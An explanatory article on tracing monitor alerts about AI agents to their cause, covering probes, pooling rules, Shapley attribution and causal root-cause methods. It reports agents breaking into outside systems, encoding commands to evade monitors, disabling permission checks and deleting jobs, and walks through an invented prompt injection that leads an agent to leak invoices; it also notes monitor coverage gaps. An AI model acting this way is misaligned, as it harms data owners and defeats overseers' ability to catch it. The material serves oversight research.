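# Locating the Cause of an Anomaly Alert in AI Oversight

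## What an alert tells a reviewer and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by acting on a computer as well as by writing text. It can search folders, run programs, open web pages and send messages. It does each of these through a tool call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software executes it, and the result comes back to the model as text. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with the instructions, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and their results in order. A step is one unit of a trajectory, usually some reasoning, an action and its result.

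Companies that run agents want to know when an agent does something harmful or strange, but the records are too long and too many for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models got into outside computer systems without authorization during security tests. The four incidents involved seven runs. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the record of one has nearly 1,900 numbered actions.

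The companies use monitors, which are programs or models that read an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations and score how suspicious or unusual they are. An alert occurs when the score passes a threshold that the operator has chosen. The reviewer receives the score and a long record, and must work out what in the record produced the score. Localization methods help by producing a pointer, which identifies an input, step, tool call or internal feature as responsible. A pointer is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the score or the behaviour, not just something plausible.

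Engineers have long done similar work on factories and computer networks, where it is called root-cause analysis. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, divide the upkeep of agent systems into four stages: monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause localization and resolution. They argue that the older techniques do not carry over directly, because agents depend on probabilistic models and choose their tools as they go. An agent can fail by reasoning badly or misusing a tool even when every server it runs on works normally.

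### How a monitor arrives at a number

Some monitors are language models. The operator gives this second model written instructions about what to look for, and it reads the trajectory as text and returns a score or a verdict.

A probe works from the inside of the model. As a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into long lists of numbers, one list per layer of the network. These numbers are the activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns of activation go with some behaviour. In its simplest form it computes

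s = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The monitored model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds little cost. In Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), researchers at the interpretability company report an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is the gaming of a task's scoring in place of doing the task, and describe probes that detect it in real time.

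Large developers combine the two kinds. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal system in order: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

Monitors also differ in when they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for test environments that looks for attempts to escape the environment or reach the internet. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A live monitor of this sort gives the reviewer the blocked call as a place to start. An offline monitor reads records after the fact, and if it scores whole trajectories, it may give the reviewer only a score.

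Much of the information an alert leaves out is lost in the last step, when many scores are combined into one. A probe can score every token and a text monitor can score every turn, but the operator usually needs a single decision about the whole run. One rule is to take the highest score, which lets a reviewer trace the alert to a single turn. Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks work roughly this way because, Anthropic explains, one flagged turn is enough to end a session. Another rule is to take the average. Many turns may then each have added a little to the score, so the reviewer can't clearly attribute the alert to one step.

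An alert's score of 0.94 can be read as a 94% chance of wrongdoing only if someone has checked the monitor's scores against known cases and found that they behave like probabilities. Often the score only ranks trajectories, and the threshold marks how far down the ranking the operator has the capacity to review.

### How much there is to review

Harmful runs are rare, and this puts a hard limit on what an alert can mean. Take an invented monitor that catches 90% of bad trajectories and wrongly flags one harmless trajectory in a thousand. Over a million trajectories, ten of them bad, it raises about 1,009 alerts, and nine of those are real. In general the real share of alerts is

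πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the proportion of bad trajectories, t the proportion of them that the monitor catches, and f the proportion of harmless ones that it flags. Here the share is about 0.9%. A perfect catch rate would barely move it, to about 1%. Cutting the false-flag rate tenfold would bring it to about 8%. The rest is triage: deciding which alerts are real, how serious they are and what to do next.

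Anthropic's search for further break-ins shows the scale of the problem. Its first scan used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts (Anthropic's word for trajectories), but missed a set of runs that also had internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from security testing, other evaluations, training environments and subagent logs. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, which Claude reviewed in a second stage. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

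A person spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million would need around 380 working years. But 9.2 million is not a count of suspicious runs, because the first stage looked for traces that harmless runs can also leave, and Anthropic deliberately made the search broad.

OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) reports that routine monitoring of tens of millions of trajectories from coding agents used by its own staff produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, fewer than one per ten thousand trajectories. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. Higher-severity cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The behaviours found included encoding commands to get around monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet.

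A team can read a thousand records, but how long that takes depends on how quickly each reviewer finds the part that matters. The same is true of the smaller number reviewed at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document by the blog ai.rud.is, a second stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 trajectories a week for researchers to review by hand.

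Totals like these also depend on how much traffic the monitors cover. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor of Anthropic's internal traffic covers 25% of the more consequential tool calls from common coding setups, but only 0.2% of other traffic with tool use. It reports that the security-test incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. A low number of alerts from that traffic is weak evidence that little happened there.

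### A ten-step example

The following case is invented. A company asks an agent to summarise some invoices and email the summary to a manager. The run goes like this:

1. The agent reads the request.
2. It opens the wrong folder.
3. It corrects this and opens the invoices.
4. It fetches a supplier's web page. The page contains a planted instruction to send the invoices to an outside address.
5. It plans to comply.
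6. It packs the files.
7. It drafts a message.
8. It sends the files to the outside address.
9. It writes the summary.
10. It emails the summary to the manager.

A monitor reads the trajectory and gives it a score of 0.94, which is above the threshold of 0.80 and correctly triggers an alert. The attack is a prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an AI model in material it will read while working. The manager, meanwhile, has the summary and no reason to suspect anything.

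### Four causes of one alert

Asked what caused this alert, four competent reviewers could name four different places in the record and all be right.

| Meaning of "cause" | Definition | In the example | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score trigger | The part of the record that raised the monitor's score | Step 8, sending the files | Tuning the monitor |
| First error | The earliest step at which the agent did something wrong, whether or not it mattered | Step 2, the wrong folder | Correcting the agent |
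| Decisive step | The earliest step whose correction alone would have changed the outcome | Step 5, the plan to comply | Rolling back the run |
| Outside source | The input from outside the agent that changed its behaviour | The page returned at step 4 | Blocking a source |

The score trigger depends on the monitor as much as on the agent. This monitor reacted to files being sent to an unfamiliar address. Another monitor, with access to the agent's reasoning, might have reacted to the plan at step 5, giving the same trajectory a different score trigger. For the person who maintains the monitor, the score trigger is the useful answer because it shows what the monitor is sensitive to. It also shows that this monitor reacts late. Used as a live check, it would have raised no alert while the agent made its plan, packed the files and drafted the message.

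The error at step 2 did no damage, and the agent corrected it in the next step. A developer who wants the agent to stop opening wrong folders can use that information, perhaps to rewrite its instructions or add training examples, though step 5 should concern the developer much more. A method that looks for first errors correctly returns step 2, but that result distracts a reviewer investigating a possible data leak.

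The decisive step is harder to identify because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Correcting step 2 would have changed nothing. Correcting any of steps 5 to 8 would have kept the invoices inside the company, so the decisive step is step 5, the earliest of these. There would also have been no leak if the agent had not fetched the page at step 4, but looking up a supplier is an ordinary thing to do while summarising its invoices, so that step was not an error. If the company had forbidden web access for this task, step 4 would have been an error, so it would have been the decisive step. Two reviewers who agree on every fact in the record can therefore still disagree on the decisive step if they disagree on what the agent was allowed to do.

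The answer also depends on the outcome in question, which here is the leak. Someone who asks only whether the manager got the summary will see a successful run with no decisive step. Wang and colleagues' general definition of an anomaly has the same weakness. It covers events that disrupt a task or prevent its effective completion, but the agent in the example completed its task. Their separate category of security anomalies, which covers actions that break security policies or access rules, fits the case much better.

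The decisive step shows an operator how much of the run can be kept in a rollback, though rolling back can't recall an email that has already been sent. Everything through step 4 is sound, so the operator can remove the planted text from the page and restart from there. Restarting just before step 8 would keep the plan, the packed files and the drafted message, and the agent might well go on to send them.

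Neither a rollback nor a better agent removes the planted instruction from the supplier's page, where the next agent to visit will find it, so the outside source deserves its own answer. Wang and colleagues write that injected prompts, malicious tool outputs and compromised environments can all produce security anomalies without any intention or malfunction on the agent's part. They add that in multi-agent systems, a compromised agent can indirectly lead others to take unauthorized actions. The alert may then come from one agent's trajectory while the planted text is in another's.

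Benchmarks for localization methods do not all label the same kind of step, so a high score on one may be weak evidence that a method gives a particular reviewer the answer they need.

Some causes are outside the trajectory. Anthropic describes the "proximate cause" of its four incidents as a configuration error in a test environment built by an outside partner, and the models' own misaligned behaviour as a second failure that the error exposed. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a wrong setting had left it open. A reviewer could find evidence of that setting in the tool results, but none of the agent's steps caused it, so a method that can only identify steps would have to identify one that was not the cause. Faults in planning and coordination among several agents raise a related difficulty. Wang and colleagues note that many of these cannot be attributed to a single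 faulty agent, but a tool that must always return one step will still do so.

### False alarms and missing records

In a second version of the example, the request itself tells the agent to send the invoices to the company's outside accountant, and the supplier's page contains nothing unusual. The monitor may still give 0.94, with step 8 as the score trigger. But there is no leak to undo and no page to block, and the wrong folder at step 2 is still irrelevant. The only useful cause to identify is in the monitor, which reacts to outside addresses whether or not the request calls for them.

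An operator who knows this can give the monitor the request along with the action, or retrain it on examples of permitted sending. Raising the threshold is cruder. A threshold of 0.95 would remove this false alarm, but also the genuine alert from the original example, which had the same score.

Something similar happened when Anthropic tested three versions of its cyberattack classifiers on the records of three of the incidents. All three versions fired within the first 7,000 tokens, while still processing the system prompt and instructions. Anthropic thinks this is probably because that text describes an offensive hacking exercise. A break-in did follow, so the alerts were justified in that sense, but the task description triggered them before the model had done anything. To find out how the classifiers scored the model's actions, Anthropic had to run them on the actions alone, without the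 instructions. Each classifier then flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the public internet. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much there.

Reviewers who see many false alarms can also start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags from its automated monitors as false positives. The flags concerned training environments rather than single runs, and dismissing them kept flawed environments in use too long. The company has since been tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A correct pointer could help by giving the reviewer something specific to check before closing the case.

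All of this depends on having a record of what the AI did. ai.rud.is describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company neither logged this employee's AI use nor covered it with its offline monitoring. The agent started subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the incident from the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this against.

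## Dividing an anomaly score among the variables behind it

Attribution means dividing a score or an outcome among the components that contributed to it. Statisticians and engineers developed the arithmetic before AI monitoring existed, for sensor readings and tables of measurements, where a component is a variable such as temperature or response time. Researchers studying AI agents now apply it to tokens, documents and steps.

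Leave-one-out is the simplest method. The investigator removes one component, computes the score again and credits the component with the difference:

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Here N is the set of all components, and v(S) is the score when only the components in the set S are present. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues call this way of assigning credit "dropout" in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015). Their detectors estimate how probable a record is, so a variable's credit is how much more probable the record becomes without it.

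Leave-one-out, which removes one component at a time, misleads when either of two components is enough to cause the anomaly. Suppose that in a variant of the invented invoice case, the agent reads two documents that carry the same planted instruction. The investigator removes documents, reruns the agent and records the monitor's new score. The score stays at 0.94 when only one document is removed, because the other is enough to cause the leak, and falls to 0.10 when both are removed. Leave-one-out therefore assigns each document a contribution of 0.94 − 0.94 = 0, and a reviewer who relied on it would clear both.

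The Shapley value avoids this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For component i it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of components and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In practical terms, the investigator starts from nothing, adds the components one at a time in every possible order, and averages the rise in the score at the moment when i goes in. Two documents have two orders. A document that goes in first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.94, a rise of 0.84, and one that goes in second adds nothing. The average is 0.42 for each, and the two values add up to the 0.84 that needed explaining.

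Equal Shapley values don't show the reviewer whether blocking one document would prevent the leak. With two full copies of the instruction, blocking one achieves nothing. Suppose instead that each document holds only half of the instruction, so that the agent leaks the invoices only if it reads both. The score is then 0.94 with both documents and 0.10 otherwise, and the Shapley values are again 0.42 and 0.42, but blocking either document prevents the leak. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, giving 0 for each copy and 0.84 for each half. So does an interaction term, v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), which is −0.84 for the copies and +0.84 for the halves.

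Copies also dilute the credit. If ten documents contain the instruction, each gets 0.084, and a ranked list could place all ten below a harmless passage that gets 0.1. An investigator who notices the duplicates can treat them as one component, which then gets the full 0.84. Siddiqui and colleagues have a sequential version of dropout that removes the best candidate, then the next best given the first removal, and so on. If the two copies were the only candidates, it would find the drop at the second removal. Among forty other documents, all the candidates for the first removal would tie at zero, so the search would have to pick one of the copies by luck.

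Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. They require the score of every subset of components, which is 1,024 scores for ten components and more than a billion for thirty, so most software instead samples the orders in which components can be added.

### Choosing a baseline

An agent can run without a document, but a detector that expects a temperature can't run without one, so the investigator has to substitute a normal or neutral value, called the baseline. The choice of baseline affects each variable's share of the score as much as the formula does.

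Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores*, describe two usual ways to score a record when some of its variables are treated as absent. One is to replace the absent variables with a fixed reference value, often zero or the average. The other is to average the score over the values they might have taken, given the variables that are present. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, calculated this average exactly for one family of detectors, which compress a record into a few numbers, reconstruct it, and score the reconstruction error. Takeishi and Kawahara objected to the averaging approach because a detector learns from normal data which values go together, and what it has learned may not hold for a record that is far from normal.

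Their own proposal is designed for anomaly scores. It keeps the present variables fixed and sets the absent ones to the values near the actual record that give the lowest score. That score shows how anomalous the fixed variables are even when the other variables fit them as well as nearby values allow.

### One reading and several ways to split it

Take two variables with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that they normally rise and fall together. A reading of (3, 0) comes in: variable 1 is three standard deviations above its average, and variable 2 is exactly at its average. A common anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

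D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the reading, μ the vector of averages and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances. It measures how far a reading is from the average after allowing for how the variables move together. For these two variables it works out as

D² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

and for (3, 0) that is 9 / 0.19 = 47.4. A common cut-off for two variables is about 7.4, so the alert is not in doubt. Had variable 2 risen to 2.7, as the correlation would lead one to expect, the score would have been only 9.0. Most of the 47.4 therefore comes from the mismatch between the variables, and the difficulty is that a mismatch belongs to both of them.

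| Method | Variable 1 | Variable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable scored alone | 9.0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, ignoring the absent variable | 47.4 | 38.4 |
| xᵢ(Σ⁻¹x)ᵢ, the Shapley split with absent variables set to the mean | 47.4 | 0 |
| Squared whitened components | 34.0 | 13.4 |
| Shapley split, ignoring absent variables | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| Conditional terms if variable 1 drives variable 2 | 9.0 | 38.4 |
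| Conditional terms if variable 2 drives variable 1 | 47.4 | 0 |

The third row multiplies each variable's deviation by the matching entry of Σ⁻¹x. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, prove that this product is the Shapley value when "absent" means "set to the mean", so the amount of computation no longer doubles with each extra variable. They also note that a contribution can be negative. For example, a reading of (3, 1) splits into 33.2 and −8.9. Variable 2's contribution is negative because it moved in the same direction as variable 1, though not as far, which makes the reading less unusual than if variable 2 had not moved. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) extends this kind of split to variables recorded as curves over time, so that each contribution belongs to one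 variable during one interval.

Whitening, in the fourth row, converts correlated variables into uncorrelated ones with variance 1. Here it multiplies the reading by Σ^(−1/2), which gives 5.83 and −3.66, whose squares sum to 47.4. But each whitened component mixes both original variables. If variable 1 alone is at fault, 13.4 points of its effect now appear under variable 2. Engineers who monitor industrial processes call this smearing. In their contribution plots, which are bar charts of each sensor's share of an alarm, a single bad sensor can raise the bars of healthy sensors that normally move with it. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, an earlier version of their paper, warn of the same effect in detectors based on reconstruction error.

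The last two rows take into account which variable drives the other. If variable 1 drives variable 2, an investigator can score variable 1 by itself, which gives 3² = 9.0, and then score variable 2 against the value that variable 1 predicts. The predicted value is 2.7, the actual value is 0, and the remaining variance is 0.19, so the term is 2.7² / 0.19 = 38.4. If variable 2 drives variable 1 instead, variable 2 is ordinary and scores 0, while variable 1 should have been near 0 and scores 3² / 0.19 = 47.4.

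For example, variable 1 could be the speed of a machine and variable 2 the flow of water through it. If the machine is a pump, its speed drives the flow. The pump is running fast but the flow has not increased, so an engineer would look for a blocked pipe. If the machine is a turbine, the flow drives its speed. The turbine is spinning too fast for an ordinary flow, so the engineer would check whether it has lost its load. The readings, the correlation and the score of 47.4 are identical in both cases, so the engineer can't tell from the score alone which part is at fault.

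A Shapley calculation doesn't settle the direction of the arrow either. In the fifth row of the table, the investigator scores each subset of variables as if the others didn't exist. Variable 1 contributes 9.0 if it goes in first and 47.4 if it goes in second, and variable 2 contributes 0 or 38.4. These are the conditional terms for the two directions of the arrow. The Shapley split of 28.2 and 19.2 is their average, so it mixes the true causal account of the machine with a false one. Takeishi and Kawahara's lowest-nearby-score baseline gives the same split here if the absent variable can move as far as necessary.

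Integrated gradients is another attribution method, and it shows how much depends on the baseline. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual reading x and adds up each variable's part in the change of score F along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

With the average (0, 0) as the baseline, variable 1 gets 47.4 and variable 2 gets 0. With (3, 2.7) as the baseline, which is the ordinary reading for a machine with variable 1 at 3, variable 1 gets 0 and variable 2 gets 38.4. The formula, the data and the detector are the same in both cases, so the change of baseline alone shifts the attribution from variable 1 to variable 2.

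### When a healthy sensor takes the credit

Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, asked whether Shapley values are worth computing to find a faulty or hacked sensor. They compared a test that flags a sensor as anomalous if its Shapley value passes a threshold with one that applies a threshold to the sensor's own score and ignores all other sensors. Both tests use the logarithm of 1/f as the score, where f is the probability density of the readings in normal operation.

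For independent sensors, the two tests are provably the same. The joint score is the sum of the individual scores, so adding a sensor raises it by the same amount in any order. The Shapley value, which averages over orders, equals that amount and only takes longer to compute. The same holds for any additive score, such as the weighted sum inside a simple probe before the squashing function is applied. Each entry's contribution to that sum is its weight times its difference from the baseline.

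The Shapley test did much worse with correlated sensors. Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8, added a constant error to sensor 2 and left sensor 1 alone. As the error grew, the probability that the Shapley test would flag the healthy sensor 1 rose towards 1. This happens because half of sensor 1's Shapley value comes from how improbable its reading is given sensor 2's reading. When sensor 2 is badly wrong, a normal reading at sensor 1 looks very improbable. The simple test does not use sensor 2 to test sensor 1, so its false-positive rate stayed flat.

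The result is less of a problem for a reviewer who ranks the variables by share than for one who applies a threshold to each share. Suppose variable 1 is faulty in the reading (3, 0). If the fault doubles, giving (6, 0), the healthy variable's share rises from 19.2 to 76.7, which would exceed almost any threshold. But the faulty variable's share also rises, from 28.2 to 112.7, so it still ranks first.

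Scoring each variable alone can also fail to explain an alert. In a reading of (1.5, −1.5), neither variable is unusual, and each scores 2.25. Together they score 45.0, because variables with a correlation of 0.9 almost never move this far in opposite directions. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser use an interaction index for such cases, which assigns 42.6 of the 45.0 to the pair and about 1.2 to each variable separately. It is more useful to tell a reviewer that the two variables disagree than to name either one.

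### How often attribution found a planted anomaly

Takeishi and Kawahara ran one of the larger early comparisons of these methods. They took normal records from six public datasets with between 6 and 274 variables, covering medical measurements, molecules and network intrusions. In each record they disturbed a single variable, usually by one to two standard deviations, so that they knew the correct answer. They then ran four kinds of detector and checked whether each attribution method ranked the disturbed variable among its top three.

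Over the 24 combinations of dataset and detector, the median hit rate was 0.85 for their method, 0.82 for integrated gradients and 0.46 for kernel SHAP, a widely used approximation of Shapley values. Kernel SHAP improved to 0.78 when its baselines were normal records close to the one under investigation, which again shows how much the baseline matters. Scoring each variable alone had a median hit rate of 0.82, but only over the half of the combinations where it is possible.

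Hit rates varied widely around the medians. On one dataset of 166 variables, scoring each variable alone had a hit rate of 0.05 with one detector and 0.98 with another. Takeishi and Kawahara's method fell to 0.17 on the largest dataset with a detector that combines its inputs in a strongly non-additive way. They concluded that no method is always best and advised using several. High hit rates are also easier to reach on the small datasets, since a random guess puts the right variable in the top three of six half the time.

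They also tested the method on real anomalies, for which nobody knew the responsible variable. As a substitute for the true answer, they trained a classifier on labelled normal and anomalous records and used the variable that mattered most to it. On the 166-variable dataset, their method had found planted faults at least 97% of the time with three of the four detectors. On real anomalies, its agreement with the classifier was 0.14 or lower with all four, on a scale where 1 means always ranking the same variable first. The classifier's answers may be wrong, because they also come from an attribution method. Still, a high success rate on isolated, random disturbances is weak evidence that the method works on real faults, which tend to affect several variables at once and spread.

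### Scoring each part against its causes

Causal root-cause analysis deals with spreading faults by asking, for each part, whether it behaved strangely given what reached it. The investigator needs a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops. The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows into it. Each variable then follows an equation

Xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of Xⱼ, Nⱼ)

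where the noise term Nⱼ stands for everything that happens at that part and not upstream of it. Normal data supply estimates of the functions and of the usual range of the noise.

Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, start by putting all variables on one scale. Their outlier score is

S(x) = −log P{ f(X) ≥ f(x) }

where f is any measure of how extreme a value is. A score of 3 means that about 5% of normal values are at least as extreme. Distance from the mean in standard deviations doesn't allow such comparisons. If Y is simply the cube of X, an extreme X produces a Y that is many more standard deviations out, and the effect looks like a far stronger anomaly than its cause. With scores based on probabilities this can't happen by a mere change of scale, and a weak outlier seldom goes together with a much stronger one.

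A variable's conditional outlier score is the same quantity computed with its parents held at their actual values. Janzing and colleagues give an example in which X and N each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y = X + N. If X is 2 and N is 1, then Y is 3. That puts Y about 2.1 standard deviations above its mean, compared with 2 for X, so a rule that picks the strongest outlier would pick Y. But given X = 2, a value of 3 for Y is unremarkable, because N is one standard deviation above its mean and is at least that high about 16% of the time.

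To divide Y's score among the parts, they rewrite Y as a function of all the noise terms and apply the Shapley formula to those. The contribution of a noise term is the change in the log-probability of so extreme an outcome when the investigator learns that term's value, averaged over the orders of learning. For this example, if "extreme" means "at least this high", the calculation goes as follows:

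- Nothing known: the chance that Y reaches 3 is 1.7%, which is a score of 4.08.
- X known to be 2: the chance is 15.9%, a score of 1.84.
- N known to be 1: the chance is 2.3%, a score of 3.78.
- Both known: Y is certain to be 3, a score of 0.

Averaged over the two orders, the upstream variable X accounts for 3.01 of the outlier score of 4.08, or about three quarters, and the noise at Y accounts for the other 1.07. The shares always add up to the target variable's outlier score.

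Janzing and colleagues also applied the method to data from English rivers. One measuring station stands just below the point where three rivers meet, and each of the three has a station upstream. On 16 March 2019, the flow at the lower station was 9.58 standard deviations above normal. Given the upstream flows, it was 2.39 standard deviations from normal, just under their threshold of 2.5. The high flow had come from upstream, and nothing unusual had happened at the lower station itself.

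The same reasoning applies to the invented invoice run. Packing files, drafting a message to a stranger and sending it (steps 6 to 8) would all be rare in invoice summaries, so each would score high on its own. But all three are expected given the plan at step 5. The plan is strange given the request, but less strange given the page the agent had just read, so the page becomes the surprising part. To quantify this, an investigator would need a good model of what an agent normally does after each kind of step.

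Budhathoki and colleagues developed the approach in 2022 into a counterfactual form, which estimates what the outlier score would have been if a given part's noise had been ordinary. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* that this form allows for faults in the parts but assumes that the links between them work. A failing router between two healthy servers would show up as noise at the receiving server, just as a slipping coupling between pump and pipe would show up in the 38.4 for the flow. Their method, BIGEN, lets the strength of each link vary and gives links as well as parts a share of the score. It uses integrated gradients instead of Shapley values, so the computation required grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

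BIGEN assumes bell-shaped noise. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a method that doesn't need this assumption. The "score" in the title is the statistical score function, the gradient of the log-probability, which gives the direction in which a reading would become more normal. SIREN trains small neural networks to estimate this function for each noise term. It then follows a path from the anomalous noise values back to ordinary ones, in small steps with some randomness, and adds up each term's share of the change. After training, it doesn't need the original data, which helps when those data are private. The contributions still sum to the total, but SIREN drops the Shapley rule that equal players get equal shares, because two parts at different places in a causal graph are not interchangeable.

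### When the graph is wrong or unknown

All of these methods take the graph as given, so an error in it leads to the wrong variable being identified as the cause. Someone who mistook the turbine for a pump would assign 38.4 of the 47.4 points to the flow of water, which was normal. The calculation wouldn't reveal the mistake, and neither would more data if both variables are normally distributed, because the arrow then fits the data equally well in either direction.

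Leaving a common cause out of the graph can mislead the attribution as badly as reversing an arrow. On 13 March 2019, all four river stations had very high conditional scores, which, taken literally, would mean four separate faults on one morning. Janzing and colleagues suggest the cause was heavy rain, which was not in their graph. They add that a high conditional score is best understood as evidence against the hypothesis that the assumed graph and equations still hold. The score doesn't distinguish between a part that may have broken and a model of the system that may have been wrong for that event.

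Investigators without a graph can try to learn one from data. Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024) did this in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* to explain a forecasting model's occasional large errors. Their method runs a causal discovery algorithm, fits an equation and a noise distribution for each variable, then computes Shapley values over the noise terms. In a simulation, they disturbed one variable, X₁, which passed the disturbance on to X₂ and from there to the quantity being forecast. Five methods that ignore causal structure almost never ranked X₁ first in 50 trials. Most of them picked X₂, the most useful variable for prediction. The method with the learned graph gave X₁ the highest share.

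That was a small system with 10,000 clean samples to learn from. Yokoyama and colleagues also found that their method can miss the source when the disturbance is smaller than the average level of the variable's ordinary noise, or when the faulty variable has no causal effect on the quantity of interest.

### Simple and causal methods on computer services

The 2026 paper by Nguyen and colleagues compares six methods on three simulated systems: an online shop, a supply chain and a set of random graphs. In the shop, slow responses at any of ten supporting services can delay order confirmation. The experimenters slowed one to three of these services and used each method to rank the possible causes. The table gives the quality of the rankings from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the true causes are always at the top. The figures are averages over lists of different lengths.

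| Method | Random graphs | Online shop | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each variable's own deviation, no graph | 42 | 44 | 62 |
| Traversal: abnormal part with normal parents | 51 | 50 | 71 |
| CIRCA: deviation from what the parents predict | 73 | 72 | 74 |
| CausalRCA: Shapley values over noise terms | 59 | 92 | 71 |
| BIGEN | 76 | 89 | 62 |
| SIREN | 85 | 92 | 84 |

Ranking parts by how unusual each one looks did worst, or tied for worst, on all three systems. In the online shop, this is because a slow service delays every service that waits for it, making those look abnormal too. The traversal rule, which makes only crude use of the graph, gained less than 10 points over this ranking on each system. Comparing each part with what its parents predict, as CIRCA does, gained about 30 points on the random graphs and in the shop. More elaborate methods did not improve results as reliably.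 CausalRCA matched SIREN in the shop, where delays simply add up, but in the supply chain it did no better than the traversal rule, which an engineer could apply by eye. BIGEN did no better there than the method without a graph. Results for most methods also varied widely between runs of the supply chain, so small differences in that column mean little.

These comparisons favour the causal methods because the experimenters gave them the true graph and created faults by disturbing the noise terms, which is the kind of fault the methods assume. An operator of real services may have an outdated diagram of which service calls which, and may face faults that the diagram leaves out, such as two services sharing an overloaded disk. The table shows how much a correct graph helps, but not how much of that advantage remains when the graph is incorrect.

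## Finding the tokens that raised a monitor's score

When the monitor is a probe, an investigator can often find where to look first without a causal graph, a baseline or a rerun of the agent. Most probes score every token in the process of producing an alert. If the operator has stored those scores, or the activations needed to recompute them, the investigator can see which tokens in the record scored high.

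A linear probe's score for token t is

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

which is the earlier probe formula applied to one token, without the final squashing function. A positive score is evidence for the behaviour the probe detects, and a negative score is evidence against it. A pooling rule then combines the token scores into one number, and the choice of rule affects both which texts raise an alert and how precisely a reviewer can trace it.

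### Six ways to pool the same scores

The table applies six pooling rules to an invented text of eight tokens with the scores −2, −2, −1, 4, 3, −1, −2, −2. The alert threshold is 0. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared these rules in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

| Rule | How it combines the scores | Result | Pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σ zₜ / n | −0.375, no alert | A share for every token |
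| Maximum | The highest zₜ | 4, alert | Token 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | The highest average over T neighbouring tokens | 3.5 for T = 2, alert | Tokens 4 and 5 |
| Last token | The final zₜ | −2, no alert | None |
| Softmax | Σ zₜ exp(zₜ/φ) / Σ exp(zₜ/φ) | 3.64 for φ = 1, alert | A share for every token, mostly token 4 |
| Attention | Σ zₜ exp(q · aₜ) / Σ exp(q · aₜ) | Depends on q | A share for every token |

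With the mean, each token contributes its score divided by eight. Tokens 4 and 5 contribute 0.5 and 0.375, and the other six contribute −1.25 in total. Anyone who checked these contributions would notice tokens 4 and 5, but nobody has a reason to check them unless there is an alert.

The maximum raises an alert and identifies token 4, but it misses token 5, which would also have raised an alert by itself. The rolling mean identifies both tokens if its window is about as long as the suspicious passage. With a window of four, the highest average falls to 1.25, and with a window of eight, the rolling mean is the same as the mean. The last-token rule always uses the final position, so it can't locate the tokens that raised the score, although the activations there may reflect the whole text.

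Softmax pooling is a weighted average that gives higher scores exponentially more weight. The temperature φ sets how steeply the weight rises with the score. At φ = 1, token 4 has 72% of the weight and the result is close to the maximum. At φ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, token 4 has 27% of the weight and the result is 0.88.

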